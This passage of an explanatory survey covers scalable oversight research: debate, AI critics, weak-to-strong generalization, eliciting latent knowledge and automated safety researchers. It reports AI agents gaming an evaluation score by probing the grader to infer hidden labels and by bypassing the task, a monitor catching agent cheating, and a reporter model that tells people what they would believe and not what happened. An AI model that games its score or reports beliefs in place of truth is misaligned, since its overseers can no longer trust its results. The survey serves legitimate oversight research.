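| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The middle column reports a demanding test, because the researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and the liar won if any of them worked. The last column shows why a debater has to commit to an answer at the start. These results are good evidence that opposing incentives can make a weak judge more accurate, but they cover only small images in which every piece of evidence was genuine.

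In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge hadn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran similar debates between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%.

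These judges lacked information that the debaters had, as in the experiment with digits. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate had mixed results there compared with letting the judge answer alone. This is discouraging for hard-to-supervise tasks, where the client may have the whole report and still be unable to judge it.

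Training models to win debates seems less risky than training them to persuade. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained to win, but found no such benefit from training a lone adviser to be convincing. That fits Wen and colleagues' results and suggests that the benefit comes from having an opponent. This is also relevant to the finding that AI can out-persuade champion debaters, because that study had nobody to answer the AI's false claims.

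Critics can help even without a full debate. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find mistakes in code. On naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred its criticism to that of human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported problems that didn't exist, though less often when it worked with a person.

Supervision gets harder as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) modelled a chain of AI systems in which each supervises a somewhat stronger one. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, it estimated that supervision would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other games, including one about finding hidden faults in code. These estimates come from a theory fitted to games between 2025 models, so the exact figures may not hold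 for newer systems. But even a 51.7% success rate is far too low for a supervisor that has to be reliable.

### Evidence that fails together

Many important questions, such as whether to sell a business, depend on dozens of considerations, none of them decisive, rather than on one disputed fact. In 2018, Irving and colleagues thought debate could handle considerations that combine by something as simple as addition, but they weren't sure it would work in general.

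Bowkis and colleagues apply the objection to the question of whether a new AI is safe to release. Suppose ten research papers each find that the AI isn't secretly pursuing aims of its own. If each paper had a 90% chance of reaching this result for a safe AI and a 30% chance for an unsafe one, each triples the odds that the AI is safe. Ten independent papers multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Someone who began with even odds would put the chance that it's unsafe at about 0.002%.

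Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, an unsafe AI would pass each test as often as a safe one. Because of that chance, the ten results together multiply the odds of safety by only about 10, and the chance of danger is about 9%. The first estimate would be wrong by a factor of more than 5,000, even if no single paper contained a mistake.

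A debater who knew about the shared theory could point it out, and the judge might correct the estimate. But some connections are unknown, and others are hard to describe. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. Choosing a few key papers simplifies the connections, but then people have to trust whoever chose them. AI research may also be more prone to the problem than human research, because copies of one model share blind spots.

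Breaking up the question doesn't remove the need for judgement either. Somebody still has to decide how well the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one, and experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a question is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but argue that existing methods provide no good way to put uncertain, connected parts back together.

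Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, because Bob states how likely each combination of Alice's claims is, rather than rating each claim separately. In principle, he can say that ten papers are probably either all right or all wrong. But his program grows exponentially with the number of claims he considers at once, and a safety assessment might cite hundreds of papers. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing new methods on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, and where the evidence is connected in complicated ways.

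### Knowing more or computing more

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, dispute the PSPACE result's assumption that AI outperforms people by solving problems that take enormous amounts of computation. They think no physical machine, however intelligent, is likely to solve the worst cases of such problems. AlphaFold probably solves what seems to be a very hard problem by having learned which proteins occur in nature. On this view, AI's main advantage is knowing facts that people haven't learned, and a theory of debate should explain how models learn the right answers.

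In their version, each round has a new question. One of the two models proposes an answer, the models exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The models never receive the true answer and can't predict exactly what will convince the judge. The theory counts how many wrong answers the first model proposes.

If the judge's verdicts are sound, the second model cannot win a round in which a correct answer has a good argument behind it, because nobody can refute that answer. Lechner and colleagues show that the second model should be penalised only for missing a refutation that existed. In one small example, two models that minimise their worst-case losses in the ordinary way can be wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average, however long they train. With the corrected penalty, they make an average of at most 1.5 mistakes in total.

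Even then, competition isn't always best. In another example, competing models can be wrong half the time, while two models that cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues constructed these examples to show what is possible, so they don't measure how often competition fails in practice. Cooperation also gives up the main safeguard in Irving and colleagues' proposal, that each model has a reason to expose the other. Cooperation makes sense only if the models aim to learn the right answer, which training was supposed to ensure.

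The result about unreliable judges is more worrying. Suppose the models could learn a task with *d* mistakes if the judge were perfect, but the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number of mistakes over a long run is close to *k*. In debate, for some tasks, it grows in proportion to *k* × *d*, even when the models cooperate. If *d* is 10 and the judge is wrong in 1% of rounds, the models could be wrong in roughly 10%, depending on constants in the theorem. These are also worst cases, and language models know a great deal before their first debate. But people judging difficult arguments will often be wrong more than 1% of the time.

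The judge also needs different evidence for the two kinds of advantage. When a model has computed more than the judge, as with the count of primes, it can lead the judge to a step that anyone could check. When it knows more, it can sometimes show the judge a source, as the debaters did with the hidden story, but knowledge drawn from a pattern in millions of cases may have no such source. If a model advises against selling the business because the situation resembles thousands of sales that went badly, its opponent can question the comparison, but neither model may be able to reduce it to a fact the client can check. The client would do better to ask how often each model's earlier predictions came true.

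## Can a model do better than the flawed labels it learns from?

Debate and AI critics are meant to make people better judges. A developer can also train on flawed judgements and rely on the model to generalise to what the judges meant. Suppose a client sorts a hundred letters into good and bad, and puts ten in the wrong pile. A new assistant who already writes well will probably work out what the client likes and ignore most of the mistakes, but one who knows nothing about letters has only the piles to learn from.

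### Weak teachers and strong students

To test this idea for superhuman AI, researchers would need people to supervise a model far more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the place of the people. Their experiment at OpenAI had three steps:

1. Train a small model on the correct answers to half of the questions, then have it label the other half, with many mistakes.
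2. Train a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the larger model can do the task.

**Weak-to-strong generalisation** means that the student does better than the small model that taught it. Burns and colleagues measured it by the **performance gap recovered** (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

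Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student gets 74%. The student has closed 14 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.7. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have if every label had been correct. A student with a high PGR can still be unreliable, as this one gets 26% of the questions wrong.

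The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 yes-or-no language tasks, including science questions and moral judgements | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Strengthening the student's confidence in its own answers, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the weakest teacher |
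| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, and sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each somewhat larger than its teacher |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the chatbot answers without the ratings, which added 10 to 20 points |

The last row matters most for RLHF, because a reward model predicts preferences. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF will probably work poorly for superhuman models. They didn't train a policy against these reward models, so even the improved ones might fail once a policy is optimised enough to exploit their errors. In chess, some students of very weak teachers did worse than the same model without extra training, so sufficiently bad labels can do harm.

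### Mistakes that are hard to copy

A student can surpass its teacher because pretraining has already taught it a great deal. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether a program does what the user asked. The labels then only have to identify that concept, not teach it. If most labels fit "this program does what the user asked" and the errors follow no pattern that the student can easily learn, the concept is the simplest thing to learn.

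The pattern of errors in the labels matters as well as their number. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. When the errors were random, the student model did far better than its labels, much as a majority vote is more accurate than individual voters who make different mistakes. When the student could reproduce the teacher's errors exactly, it hardly improved on the teacher.

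With unlimited data, plain training would make the student a perfect copy of its teacher, with a PGR of zero. In the experiments, students with much weaker teachers often improved and then got worse within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks and 5 on chatbot preferences, but the researchers needed the correct labels to find that moment.

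The confidence method in the table reduces this copying by changing what the student trains towards:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the student predicts that it is true. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, which is closer to the student's prediction than to the teacher's. α is 0 at the start of training, so the student learns the task from the teacher's labels before its own predictions affect the target. Like other rewards for confidence, this method also reinforces the student's mistakes. It slightly reduced the performance of smaller students, which had less knowledge to draw on.

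A theoretical analysis in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports the warning about long training. It also concludes that even a strong student needs a teacher that is fairly accurate and well calibrated, meaning that the teacher's confidence matches how often it is right.

People could be worse teachers than the small models because their mistakes may be easier for a student to copy. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but they had never trained to predict a small model's output. Language models do train on an enormous amount of human writing, so a superhuman model could probably predict human mistakes easily.

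The experiments may also have been too easy, because the students' pretraining text included people doing similar tasks well, whereas it wouldn't contain superhuman knowledge. Burns and colleagues tested part of this worry with image models pretrained on unlabelled images. The teacher classified 56.6% of images correctly, the student 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. So a student can use knowledge that nobody had put into words for it, though recognising everyday objects is well within human ability.

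### The diamond in the vault

A model that knows both the truth and what people believe can fit human labels by reporting either one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond by controlling a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they watch the forecast video and approve plans if it shows the diamond on its pedestal at the end.

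A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce the same video. But to forecast that video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent what really happened. To access this knowledge, the developer adds a **reporter**, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The developer trains the reporter on simple plans, where people can be sure what happened. Two very different reporters would answer every training question correctly. The **direct translator** expresses the predictor's information in human terms. The **human simulator** answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

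| What happens to the diamond | Direct translator: is it still there? | Human simulator: is it still there? |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, where people can't give the right label. If a person mislabels even one example in training, the human simulator fits the data better, because it predicts the mistake.

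The developer might ask a person to plan tricky thefts and label them, since the planner knows what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that people could find, and the planner uses one of them. A colleague who watches the video might check only a few others and conclude that nothing was stolen. A reporter that simulated the colleague would get the answer wrong, so training would change it. But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100 flaws. That reporter would pass every such test and still miss a theft that relied on a flaw no person could find.

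Christiano and colleagues deliberately search for any case in which a training method could fail, so their examples don't show how likely failure is. The translator might be easier to learn, since the predictor has already done most of the computation it needs. The finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes is weak evidence for this, because those students had no practice in imitating their teachers.

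### From easy questions to hard ones

The plan for the vault also assumes that training on easy questions improves answers to hard ones. Researchers can test this separately by using correct labels throughout and changing only the difficulty.

Burns and colleagues trained models on chess puzzles with low difficulty ratings, in some runs no higher than 800. The models improved on average, often even on puzzles rated 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse.

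*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found a similar limit outside chess, using six benchmarks that were each divided into ten levels of difficulty. Training helped less as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, whether models trained on easy problems and were tested on hard ones or the reverse. This held across model families and sizes, so a larger model doesn't obviously solve the problem.

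The training method can affect whether a model that learns from easy cases gets better at hard ones. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on simpler versions of a task improved on more complex ones with every method except plain imitation of the answers. *MetaLint* (2025) describes a similar pattern in checking code for bad practices. Imitating answers about easy cases made one small model worse at hard cases, apparently because it memorised the examples. Further training on comparisons between answers then helped it with hard cases.

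Training on a mix of easy and hard problems seems to work best. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model attempted mathematics problems and learned from a teacher model's feedback on its attempts. Students that saw only primary-school problems, or only extremely hard ones, generally did worse than those that saw a mixture. A developer should therefore collect labels both on easy tasks and on the hardest tasks that people can still judge reliably.

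### Training without labels

If the model has already learned the answers, the developer may not need to supply any labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents **internal coherence maximisation**, which searches for a set of labels that fit together. In the version for large datasets, the model first labels every question. A program then removes contradictions, such as labels that mark both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

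Next, the program divides the questions into several groups. For each group, a copy of the model trains on the labels of all the other groups, then relabels that group. The program removes any new contradictions and repeats the process. This tends to change only the labels that don't fit the pattern of the others.

According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), methods that optimize for coherence have performed as well as training on correct labels. The paper describes coherence as a form of simplicity, because a pretrained model can describe a coherent set of answers briefly. Preferring such sets keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in a small labelled sample.

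A coherent set of labels can still be wrong. If the model reversed every preference between two answers, the set would be just as free of contradictions. A few reliable labels can rule out the reversed set, but they help much less against the human simulator, whose answers coherently describe the world as people believe it to be. To rule out the simulator, the developer would need reliable labels on questions that people usually get wrong.

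### AI agents that improve the methods

In 2026, researchers began to use AI agents to search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to raise PGR. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and both predicted which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

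One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that reverses when the two answers swap places. This pattern separates the answers into two kinds but doesn't show which kind is better. The method uses the teacher's labels to decide that, and for this step the labels only have to be right more often than wrong. The method then gives most weight to examples where the pattern and the teacher agree, and trains the student to be confident and to pick the same answer in either order.

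The 0.97 figure probably overstates how well such methods work elsewhere, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the test score each time. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another method failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

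The agents also raised the score without solving the problem, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed a single answer, resubmitted, and used the change in score to work out the correct label. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which worked, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a wider set of targets. The targets were ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each behaviour, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train a small model out of it.

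On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five of these scores, so closing 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would earn zero. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the distance. For all ten behaviours, they also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods that optimised for only one benchmark didn't generalise.

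Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the safety researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so this doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

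In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap in safety scores, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same automated audit that produced these figures, and the audit covers only the ten behaviours, so the two versions may differ more than their scores do.

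All of these agents relied on a score they could check repeatedly, as AlphaGo Zero relied on the result of each game. Without it, they couldn't have told a good idea from one that merely sounded good. Chen and colleagues chose behaviours with public benchmarks for this reason, and contrasted them with harder problems such as eliciting latent knowledge. For weak-to-strong training, the score is PGR, which depends on correct labels that the researchers hide from the agents. A developer who needs the method because nobody has correct labels can't calculate PGR for that task. The agents can only improve the method on tasks that do have correct labels, and somebody has to decide whether the improvement will carry over.

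### Predicting success without observing it

Bowkis and colleagues call the task the developer cares about the **true task**, and the easier task used for training the **training proxy**. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The developer could train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those results are known. An AI that does this well has probably learned a lot about how models behave. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the AI has learned to predict the results of bad tests, and nobody can grade the new experiments it designs to check whether they work.

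The chess puzzles show how easily a partial check can mislead. A model trained on easy puzzles often improved at every level up to a rating of 1500, but it did not improve above 2000. People who could only mark puzzles rated up to 1500 would see only the improvement, and might reasonably expect it to continue at harder levels.

Some people expect that reinforcement learning on more and more checkable tasks will eventually improve performance on uncheckable ones too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that models' good writing is little evidence for this, because writing is easy to supervise and developers have been able to train on it fairly directly.

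They see two ways to find out whether a training proxy works. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict it, which would require both theory and many experiments. Or they could improve people's ability to judge the true task, for instance through debate, and use those judgements to test the finished model. Testing takes fewer judgements than training, so this could be practical even if each judgement were slow and expensive. The test could still mislead, though, because separate pieces of evidence can be wrong for the same reason.

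Bowkis and colleagues also suggest practising on research projects that people finished after the model's training data ends. The researchers know how each project turned out and the model doesn't, so they can compare training proxies by how well the resulting models do. This would be more realistic than a small model teaching a larger one. But finished projects involve problems that people could solve, and a proxy that works on those could still fail on problems they can't.
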